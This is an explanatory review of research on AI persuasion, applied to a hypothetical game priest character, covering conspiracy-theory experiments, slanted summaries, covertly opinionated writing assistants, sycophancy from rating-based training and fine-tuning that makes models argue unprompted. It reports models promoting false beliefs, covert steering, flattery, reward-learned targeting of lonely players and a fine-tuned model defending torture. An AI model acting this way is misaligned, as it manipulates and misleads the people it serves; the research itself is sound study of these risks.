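If people respond to evidence, a model should be less persuasive when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and a model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The table shows how belief changed on a 0 to 100 scale.

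| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, yet most models raised belief in them about as well as they lowered it. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theories the researchers told it to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

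The accuracy instruction required GPT-4o to persuade using only truthful arguments. This cut the increase in false belief by roughly two-thirds, and the model still corrected false beliefs about as well as it did without the instruction. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

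The model did this partly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Even without the accuracy instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised false belief by about 11 points. A studio that checks each of the priest's statements separately could therefore approve them all even though the sermon as a whole is misleading.

False beliefs were at least easy to correct straight away. After the conversations with the first GPT-4o model, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the first AI's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants received the correction within minutes, so the experiment does not show whether it would work on someone who had held the belief for months.

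Two other results are relevant to how a studio would notice a problem. In exploratory analyses, arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that had not come up in the conversation, so a creed about fate might affect related views too. When participants drafted social media posts, the model's arguments for a theory had much less effect on what they were willing to share than its arguments against it. Players might therefore change their minds without saying so on the game's forum.

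### People argue back less with a machine

The listener's behaviour also affects how persuasive an argument is. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

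The reason seems to be that people see little point in trying to convince an AI. In pilot studies, many described its position as hard-coded. When another person disagrees with us, we usually look for objections, and finding them helps us keep our own view. Tomaino argues that people do this less with a machine.

In the debate experiment reported by Reason, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed it was human. The researchers speculate that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which people were more open to opposing views labelled as coming from AI. The researchers note that this openness does not depend on whether the information is accurate.

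However, an AI label does not always make a difference. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 experiment in which people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell about as much when they thought a human expert was writing to them as when they thought an AI was. Participants in Tomaino's experiments thought the human was another participant, and people may argue less with an expert than with an equal. People might also argue back against either a human or an AI when a firmly held belief is at stake.

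Trust in AI helps persuasion but isn't necessary for it. Across three experiments on debunking, each additional point on a seven-point trust scale added about 2 points to the effect, but even people with fairly low trust shifted their beliefs by almost 11 points. In the study where a model argued both for and against conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which is mildly reassuring for a product whose players talk to models every day.

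This matters for a game because players have even less reason to argue with the priest than with a chatbot. They know that a studio gave him his faith, and winning an argument with him probably earns them nothing. A player who doesn't object to a sermon may think they are just being polite or impatient, and still be more open to its message.

### The case for optimism

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the importance of facts as good news. On this view, models persuade as people do, with evidence and argument, and have no special wording that gets past people's judgement. The psychological tricks that people fear most add less. If a model makes things up, people should learn to distrust it, and it will lose its influence.

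Some of the evidence supports this. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments give better support. Changes of mind of 40 points or more were more common when the first GPT-4o model argued against a conspiracy theory (16% of people) than when it argued for one (7%).

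People respond to apparent evidence, and during a conversation they usually can't check whether it is real. In the *Science* study, accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the study's most persuasive settings gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

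Being misled did not make people warier either. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose slightly more among people the model had argued into a theory than among people it had argued out of one. The first group also rated the model's arguments as stronger and less adversarial. Distrust might still develop later, as it did among the quiz takers who were sure of the right answer.

Stafford expects persuasion in the long run to favour whoever has the facts on their side. This seems plausible for vaccines or the moon landing, where newspapers and experts keep correcting false claims. Facts offer less protection against the priest's creed that people do better to accept their lot, because that is partly a question of values, which fact-checking cannot settle.

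### What the priest has to work with

Speaking in short lines would probably take away the priest's advantage over skilled human speakers, just as limits on length and speed took away the models' advantage over the debaters. It also lets him make only a few claims per visit, and most of those will be about the game world.

The priest's natural methods, telling stories and appealing to values and feelings, are also among the weaker ones. They are much like those of the model that had to argue without facts. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that human conversations built on stories, values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those built on information.

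Two rough calculations suggest how much persuasive effect could remain without factual claims. If the creed is like a conspiracy theory, the conversations without facts suggest an effect of about 2 points. The effect could be larger if the creed is more like a political opinion. The average conversation in the *Science* study contained 5.6 checkable claims and moved people by 9.4 points, so subtracting 0.3 points for each claim leaves nearly 8. A creed about how to live is probably closer to a political opinion, but nobody has measured this. Both figures assume a whole conversation devoted to changing the listener's mind.

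Accuracy is hard to use as a safeguard when a game's lore is invented. Suppose a priest in the game says that a saint saved the village from a flood by sitting still and trusting the river. The story is true in the game if the studio or the model decides it is, so nobody can check it, and telling the model to be accurate doesn't prevent it. The priest can always invent a saint whose life supports the creed, whereas a conspiracy theorist has to work with real facts that often contradict the theory. It is unknown whether players treat such stories as evidence about real life.

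The accuracy instruction could still limit what the priest says about real people. "Those who stop struggling sleep better" is a claim about human beings, even when a game character says it, and a player could easily remember it as advice. If the studio lets the priest discuss the player's own life, he can supplement his legends with the kind of practical detail that helped GPT-4 in the vegan experiment, for example by telling a tired player to stop applying for promotions.

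## How models come to persuade without being told to

The priest argues for the creed because the studio instructed the model to make him do so. The same language model may also voice the village herbalist, write the history books in the temple library and suggest replies to players who have no keyboard. It can change what players believe in these roles too, even without any instruction to persuade. Its ordinary answers resemble those of someone trying to persuade, the facts it presents can be slanted, and its training can reward flattery or leave it with a habit of arguing. Researchers have seldom measured the effect on beliefs directly. Most have counted persuasive language or secretly instructed a model to take a side.

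### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked for any. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from 40 questions from Reddit forums about mental health, politics, marketing and everyday science. One prompt made a model play the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and a separate prompt produced the AI's replies. For comparison, the prompt in some conversations told the AI to be persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models studied, then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40.

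At least one persuasion technique appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI replies written without an instruction to persuade, and in 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique, "logical appeal", appeared in 68.9% of the AI's replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony than the AI did, and only people used threats.

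Poungpeth and colleagues caution that these figures count persuasion techniques, not changes in people's views. The list of techniques is also so broad that a helpful answer can hardly avoid using one. In one example the researchers gave the labelling model, a plain explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal.

The labels were also imprecise. When the researchers checked them against those of two human experts, only about 58% matched a technique that either expert had chosen. The labelling model also ran with different settings on the Reddit comments and was less accurate there (73%, against 98% on the AI's replies), so some of the gap between people and models may come from the labelling. The study doesn't show that nearly every AI reply is persuasive.

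Models told to persuade are most effective when they supply information, and the audit shows that models already give reasons and evidence by default. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose by only 8.4 percentage points, while framing (presenting something in a favourable or unfavourable light) rose by 18.4 points from 34.3%. An instruction to persuade therefore mostly makes a model do more of what it already does, although questions that encourage the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points and almost disappeared.

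The topic of a conversation affected the models' persuasion techniques more than the user's manner did. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Argumentative users got much the same mix of techniques as friendly ones. The models also differed, with Claude Sonnet 4 leaning towards logic and evidence and Qwen3 towards warmth and affirmation.

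A player who tells the herbalist about sleeping badly will therefore probably get reasons, evidence and some encouragement for whatever the herbalist recommends. That is fine if the advice is sound. The danger depends on what the model tends to recommend or emphasise.

### A slant in correct answers

A summary has to leave things out. An account of a strike can open with the workers' wages or with the shops that ran out of food, and be accurate either way. Historians differ in what they emphasize, but a popular model may give everyone who asks the same emphasis.

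In the *PNAS Nexus* experiment that Dolan described, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects opinions. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, they had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

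Participants read summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers instructed GPT-4o in the system prompt to act as a historian and teacher. For two others, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

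| Summary | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Effect compared with Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point, equivalent to 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is small next to the 9 to 13 points from conversations meant to persuade. But it came from two short accounts of events, one a century old and the other half a century old, and it was half as large as the effect of a deliberate liberal slant.

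This result is less solid than it first appears. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and further tests moderately supported there being no effect. This should lower confidence in the overall finding but doesn't refute it, because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. The experiment also compared the summaries with Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own, so it shows that the two sources leave readers with different opinions but doesn't show which source is closer to neutral.

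Both events were also protests that the left tends to admire. Shu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's summaries of a wider range of events, including anti-union protests and race riots, and found that the default framing was usually liberal too. This persisted when they dropped the instruction to act as a historian. They did not test how those other summaries affected readers.

Karell, the study's senior author, told AlphaGalileo that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Nobody has shown that they do. The weak effect of hidden arguments in the experiment by Velez and colleagues is some evidence against compounding, although slanted framing could appear in every answer about history or politics, not just in occasional remarks about one policy.

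*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier pair of experiments in which people scored higher on a knowledge test after reading AI summaries than after reading expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. The clear writing that helps readers remember the facts may also help the framing stick, although neither study tested that.

AI news summaries can slant left or right. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) analysed 20,344 news summaries on five issues, including abortion and gun control, and found that the default summaries from several models leaned liberal. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries by AI browsers were on the whole less politically biased than the articles. When the summary of a neutral article was slanted, it usually leaned the same way as the news outlet.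 Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% got left-leaning ones. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. Differences between the articles may explain this pattern, and neither study measured readers' opinions.

The temple library could have both problems. If the model writes the history of a failed peasants' revolt without any source material, whether the rebels look brave or foolish depends on how the model tends to frame such events. If it works from the studio's background notes, it will probably pick up their slant. If a writer drafted those notes in the voice of the priest's order for atmosphere, the whole library could end up teaching that revolt is futile.

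### Help with writing

A model can influence people by helping them write, as well as through what they read. People who write with its help can end up putting its ideas in their own words.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

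People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in their posts. Their answers in a later survey also shifted. Of those who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant and 26% of those who had the critical one. Jakesch and colleagues put these shifts at 0.22 and 0.19 SD, equivalent to roughly 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25.

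Few people noticed that the assistant favoured one side. Even among writers whose own view it contradicted, only 30% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 11.5% of people's sentences came entirely from the assistant, and the posts of those who took four to six minutes still leaned towards its side, so people weren't just accepting suggestions to finish sooner.

The researchers chose which side the assistant would take and pushed it strongly in that direction, so their results are evidence about covert steering. They show how much influence this kind of product can have, but an accidental slant would usually be weaker.

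In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how the influence works. They had 19 people write with a similar opinionated assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. A suggestion typically arrived before the writer had worked out what to say. The writer then stopped looking for their own ideas and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. If they did, they kept it and added examples from their own life.

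Participants accepted suggestions they agreed with, and they agreed easily. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Participants felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they did not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Some wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, so the assistant still determined what they wrote about.

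Logs from 1,291 writing sessions fit this account. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent time reading and judging its suggestions. Topics the assistant raised also appeared more often in the finished essays, even after the researchers adjusted for text that writers had accepted directly.

Ordinary assistants with no position to promote also change what people seem to think. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, wrote a paragraph about each, and then received an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing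 which ones involved AI. They judged the same writers to be more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points) when the writers had AI help.

That experiment measured how writers came across, not whether their beliefs changed. A follow-up looked at the effect on readers, who trusted AI-assisted writers more. The more the AI had distorted how a writer came across, the more the AI-assisted text persuaded readers. A player who uses a model to draft a post for the game's forum could therefore influence other players in a way that neither the player nor the studio intended.

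*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) points in the opposite direction. People who relied heavily on a model to write an essay were 68.9% more likely to end up with a neutral one than people who wrote without it. The two results may be compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, so it had a position to strengthen. Someone who leaves most of an essay to the model may never give it a position, so the model defaults to a cautious one. In both cases, the text no longer quite matches what the person thinks. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also found that models changed the claims in some essays when asked only to correct the grammar.

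An assistant can only pass on a slant that it has. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) notes that experiments on whether gender bias spreads from an assistant to its user's writing have had mixed results. It says that where bias did not spread, the likely reason is that the assistant showed no measurable bias.

In the fantasy game, the closest thing to a writing assistant is the list of suggested replies. Suppose the model offers "Teach me to let go" and "I have fought for too long". Both are natural replies to a priest, but neither questions the creed. A player who would have typed an objection picks the closer of the two, and so expresses acceptance instead of just hearing about it. The suggestions could have this effect even if the studio had told the priest himself to stay neutral. No experiment has tested reply menus, but the interviews suggest that which ideas are offered matters more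 than whether people are free to refuse them.

### Training that rewards approval

A model can also learn to influence people because doing so led to good ratings in training. Developers commonly collect judgements of a model's replies from paid raters, or from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They use these judgements to train a second model that predicts how much people will like a reply. Then they adjust the first model to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely.

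Suppose that people approve of 60% of replies that correct them politely and 66% of replies that agree with them. Most of the ratings reward helpfulness, as the developer intended, but agreeing scores higher on average than correcting. Training therefore keeps making the model more agreeable, even after it agrees 6% more often, for as long as agreement raises its score and no other reward counteracts this. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

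In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Barnes had predicted something similar in 2021 about training on naive customer feedback.

The same process can produce manipulation aimed at a few people. Suppose the studio trains its priest on players' ratings, and in some replies the priest tells the player that nobody else understands them. This delights a few lonely players and puts off everyone else. The approval rates below are invented.

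| What the priest does | Lonely players (2%) | Other players (98%) | All players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never says it | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Says it to everyone | 90% | 30% | 31.2% |
| Says it only to lonely players | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Suppose lonely players rate a reply highly but most other players rate it very poorly. Training would soon remove a general habit of saying it. But the model reads what a player types before it replies, so if lonely players tend to write recognisable things, the most rewarding policy is to say it only to them. This can happen without anyone at the studio wanting it or the model planning it. The studio would see a slightly better average rating, and a tester who isn't lonely could play for weeks without meeting the problem.

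Sycophancy may not seem like persuasion, since a flatterer tells people what they already believe. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues show how far a model can yield to a user. They had 266 people each discuss one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. The others debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot set up to oppose them, which in some cases also had personal information about the participant.

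Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved much more, towards the participant's. Personal information increased both shifts, and both were most likely when participants told a story from their own lives.

The contrast with the large effects in other experiments has at least two possible explanations. An experiment with three groups of about 90 people can easily miss an effect of 4 points. The chatbot may also have been less persuasive because it conceded points to users. If the second explanation is right, sycophancy partly protects people from being talked into new views, but also makes them more likely to hear their own views repeated back.

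This could lead the priest to give two different sermons from the same system prompt. He softens the creed until little of it remains when a player objects, but agrees warmly and at length with a player who already suspects that effort is pointless. The average belief across players might hardly change, even as some became much surer of what they already thought. At the extreme, a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's delusions. A survey that asks only whether players agree with fatalism could miss the milder cases, because someone who already agreed can become more certain without changing their answer.

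### Fine-tuning on persuasive text

A company that wants a model to sound a particular way often fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. The effects can extend well beyond those examples.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, would try to persuade users when its system prompt didn't tell it to. They used 600 claims, ranging from accepted facts to conspiracy theories and monstrous proposals. For each claim, a simulated user expressed doubt or opposition, and another model judged whether Qwen's reply tried to persuade the user of the claim.

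Chang and colleagues first tried steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. They extracted patterns for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating characters, and built another from examples of persuasion. The steered models showed the expected traits but hardly argued more, and on several kinds of topic they argued slightly less. One of the larger increases, from 24% to 28%, was for the hallucinating character on conspiracy theories.

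Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the model on about a thousand arguments for 56 harmless claims. They took the arguments from a collection published by Anthropic and left out any labeled as deceptive in the collection. The table shows how often the model then tried to persuade the user of the claim.

| Kind of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
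| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issue | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI and similar | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The original model usually replied to a doubtful user by setting out both sides. The fine-tuned model more often picked a side and argued for it, even on whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled. When a simulated user said that kidnapping and torture are wrong, the fine-tuned model answered that they might sometimes be necessary.

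That last reply is alarming, but it was rare. If the 600 claims are spread evenly over the six categories, the rise from 0% to 4% is four claims out of a hundred. Chance could explain that rise, and also the one from 25% to 33%, but it is an unlikely explanation for the much larger rise on conspiracy theories. The model may have learned to argue for whatever claim was under discussion, rather than to favor conspiracy theories in particular, because each training example was a claim followed by an argument for it.

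Fine-tuning on replies in the voice of an evil character raised the rate of attempts to persuade users of plainly harmful claims from 0% to 82%, and lowered the rate of attempts to persuade them of accepted facts from 91% to 6%. This result matters to game studios that want a model to voice villains, though the training replies were cruder than those a game would probably use.

Chang and colleagues tested one small model and measured only its attempts to persuade, which another model judged without a human check. They did not show that anyone would have changed their mind. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes an October experiment that partly fills this gap. The researchers trained another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in stages and had 835 Americans read what it wrote on ten political issues.

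The first stage used web pages about conspiracy theories, partly because the model otherwise still refused some requests to write persuasively. The second used the same Anthropic collection of arguments. The third trained the model to prefer the more persuasive argument in pairs from that collection. Texts from the second stage changed readers' attitudes 73% more than texts from the first, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers detected no further increase from the third stage.

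Dalmiere and colleagues deliberately trained for persuasion, so their experiment shows how such training can affect a model's ability to persuade, but not whether the model would do so unasked. Together with the work of Chang and colleagues, it suggests that training a small model on a few hundred to a thousand written arguments can make it both more likely to argue and better at it. However, the two teams used different models, and nobody has yet shown both effects in the same one.

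The measured size of the effect may be unreliable. GPT-4, given a persuasive prompt and personal details about each reader, moved people no more than a neutral text did, which is hard to reconcile with most other experiments. The result also differs from that of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that selecting persuasive replies helped but imitating persuasive conversations did not. One possible reason is that the third stage reused arguments from the second, leaving the model little new to learn. Another is that a small model with its refusals removed has more to gain from imitation than a model that already argues well.

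A studio could easily repeat the second stage by accident. To get the priest's voice right, it might fine-tune the model on a thousand sermons by its writers. If it then used the same model for the herbalist, she might start to argue for claims too, perhaps including claims about the real world that a player had only mentioned in passing. It is unknown whether fictional sermons have this effect. If they do, nobody would find the cause in the herbalist's system prompt, because the tendency would be in the model itself.

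## Game characters, companions and role-play

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a game character who recruits players to an invented faith changes what they believe outside the game. The indirect evidence comes from experiments on stories, on models that write in character and on attachment to chatbots, and from some alarming individual cases. It suggests that the fictional setting protects players less than a studio might hope, and that such a character becomes riskier once it talks about the player's own life.

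### AI characters already in games

Several games already let players talk freely to their characters. In *Where Winds Meet*, an action game set in tenth-century China, writers scripted most of the dialogue, but some characters open a chat window where the player can type anything. The game sets a loose goal, such as cheering a character up or persuading him to drink less, so the player does the persuading here. Friendly talk raises a friendship score that unlocks small rewards, according to All Things How's *Where Winds Meet's AI NPCs Are Already Being Pushed*.

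Fans have added similar conversations to the fantasy game *Skyrim* with a modification called Mantella. The mystery game *Vaudeville* also uses AI characters. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) describes a demonstration by the publisher Ubisoft in which players could plan a heist with its characters or ignore it and talk about something else.

Researchers have mostly studied whether these characters are believable and fun. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42 papers on AI characters and similar agents. The review covers believability, coherence, delays and player experience, but reports no measurements of players' beliefs. Hallucination was the most common safety concern in the papers, followed by bias, and the review does not list persuasion among the concerns.

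The typical user study had 25 to 30 participants, often students from one place. If a researcher split 30 players into two equal groups and asked them about fatalism, the samples would be far too small to detect a 4-point effect. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 9 points.

The systems also had few safeguards. In 37 of the 42 papers, the developers relied on a role description in the system prompt to control the character's behavior. Only two teams built a guardrail that operates during play.

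### How the creed leaves the temple

The priest's system prompt describes his creed, but it can't cover every question a player might ask, such as why the poor should accept a cruel lord or whether a sick man should refuse medicine. The model has to improvise, and it has learned plenty of relevant material in training, including Stoic advice about things beyond our control, Buddhist teaching on craving, Christian sermons on providence and political arguments for leaving the social order alone.

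Mian and colleagues cite a project in which short personality prompts could not cover every scenario, and GPT filled the gaps with unintended violence. A studio would probably notice if a priest character suddenly threatened people, but it might not notice if he borrowed from a real religion, because the borrowed material would suit him.

These borrowed arguments do not depend on the fiction. "You can't control what others think of you, so stop worrying" is an equally good or bad argument in the game and in the player's own life, so knowing that the priest's god is invented gives the player no reason to reject it.

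Characters can also talk about the real world when a player invites them to. A player of *Where Winds Meet* asked what to cook with only ketchup and potatoes. The character suggested fried potatoes with ketchup, then pointed out that ketchup did not exist in Song dynasty China. The priest could handle a request for careers advice in the same way.

It is less clear whether speaking in character makes a model's arguments more or less persuasive. The nearest test is *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which 4,955 Americans saw messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some messages plainly and others in the language of Democrats or Republicans.

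When GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the reader's own party, its messages were 1.2 percentage points more persuasive than the plain version if they argued for a position, and 1.3 points less persuasive if they argued against one. Chance could explain both differences. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may have imitated the parties badly.

This gives a studio no reason to think the priest's voice makes him more or less persuasive. The readers saw single messages and did not know a model was playing a part, so the experiment can't show whether people discount an argument because a fictional character makes it.

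### Absorption in a story

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied transportation, their term for absorption in a story, using written stories. More absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs the story implied and found fewer false notes in it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

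A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found that stories shifted beliefs toward those in the story, with an average correlation of 0.17. In an experiment with two equal groups, that corresponds to about 0.35 SD, or 9 points on a scale with an SD of 25. The evidence was mixed on whether fiction worked less well than true stories. Saying that a game is only fiction is therefore a weak defence against concerns about persuasion, although reading a story differs from arguing with a character in one.

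Fewer studies have tested AI-written fiction. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. It uses a person's circumstances to write an opening, then suggests short continuations as the person types. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, used a scenario in which cuts to training grants had left the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. Another, with 894 people, used a scenario in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life.

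The researchers compared these stories with an expert-written story on the same subject and with stories written using the same system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much more strongly people felt that the issue affected their own lives and how much more they supported policies to address it.

| Issue | Comparison | Felt closeness (SD) | Policy support (SD) |
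|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

On a scale with an SD of 25, the largest effect on policy support (0.67 SD) would be about 17 points and the smallest would be 2.5. The gap may be partly due to the more sensitive survey questions used in the second experiment. Familiarity with the subject probably mattered too. In the science experiment, people who already knew the subject hardly changed their views on funding, while those who knew little about it moved by 0.21 to 0.32 SD.

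Ashkinaze and colleagues also examined why attitudes changed. Felt closeness accounted for most of the change they could explain, and absorption added little on its own. This is only suggestive, because they did not assign closeness at random. If closeness does matter more, a studio may worry too much about the priest's legends, and a remark like "You told me your sister stopped calling. What would it be like to stop waiting?" deserves more attention. That remark invites the player to imagine their own life under the creed, much as the system invited people to imagine a future without enough doctors.

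The comparison is limited because participants knew they were writing about themselves and a real issue, whereas a player in the temple may be speaking as a fictional character about a fictional problem.

The priest's own life story might also help him persuade the player. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment with AI-written stories about civic issues. Readers respected and trusted people with other perspectives more after reading stories full of experience than after reading stories full of opinion. A priest who describes burying his son may therefore gain more of the player's trust than one who recites doctrine, although the experiment did not test whether readers adopted the other view. Several participants were upset to learn that an AI had written the stories, but a game's players might know from the start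 that an AI writes the priest's lines.

Games differ from written stories because the player makes choices, and those choices can undermine the message. In 2016, Gina Roussos and John Dovidio tested *Spent*, an online game about living in poverty, and found that playing it did not make people more sympathetic to the poor overall. One likely reason is that making decisions for the character made poverty look like something a person can control.

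This should reassure a studio about fatalism in particular. Most fantasy games reward effort, since players who practise and gain levels eventually beat the dragon. Hours of that experience contradict a creed of acceptance, unless taking its vows is the easiest way to win.

### Attachment over many sessions

A player may also start to trust the priest because they like him. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided intimacy that audiences feel with television performers. An AI character can make that intimacy feel less one-sided, because it answers the player and may remember earlier conversations.

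In *Sophia Project*, Chelli and Batista had 30 people play two versions of a farming game, one with a scripted character and one with a ChatGPT-based character that tracked trust and affection and remembered past events. Average satisfaction was 4.6 out of 5 with the AI character, compared with 3.2 with the scripted one, and conversations lasted 40% longer. One player said it felt as if the AI character "actually remembered what I said". Chelli and Batista were testing their own system, and 18 of the players were computer science and game design students, so other players might be less impressed.

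*Tailored to you* (2026) summarises stronger evidence from Kirk and colleagues, who ran a long randomised trial in which chatbots sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. Seeking a relationship had some effect on attachment. Personalising the chatbot did not make it more appealing or affect users' social and emotional health.

Neither experiment tested whether attached users are easier to persuade, which is what a studio most needs to know. It seems likely, but people also argue with their friends, and someone fond of the priest may feel free to tease him about his religion.

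Current game characters may be poor at keeping a relationship going. Only 31% of the systems that Mian and colleagues reviewed had long-term memory, and characters routinely contradicted themselves within a single session. If a player tells a priest about their brother's funeral and the priest asks how the brother is the next day, the player will trust the priest less. This limit is technical, though, and will probably shrink.

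People usually use companion apps for the relationship, and these apps have fewer distractions from it. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Among those who had an AI companion, almost half in Australia called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

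The 68% may matter more to a game studio than the 33%. A young player who already asks a chatbot about school or a breakup could easily ask the priest too, and might take his answer as advice even though he is a fictional character.

In a survey of young people by the Christian organisation Young Life, most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). When people confide what they are ashamed of, they give a model far more information it could use to influence them than their age and political party would.

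Knowing how a model works does not necessarily prevent attachment. The Cognitive Revolution's *Mind Hacked by AI* retells an account that a software engineer interested in AI safety posted online in January 2023. He had dismissed language models as autocomplete, then asked one to play an ideal girlfriend called Charlotte. After several days of long conversations, mostly about philosophy, he had fallen in love with the character and was planning a better system that would let her remember him. The feeling faded after he restarted the chat and the model played Charlotte as someone who boasted of manipulating people.

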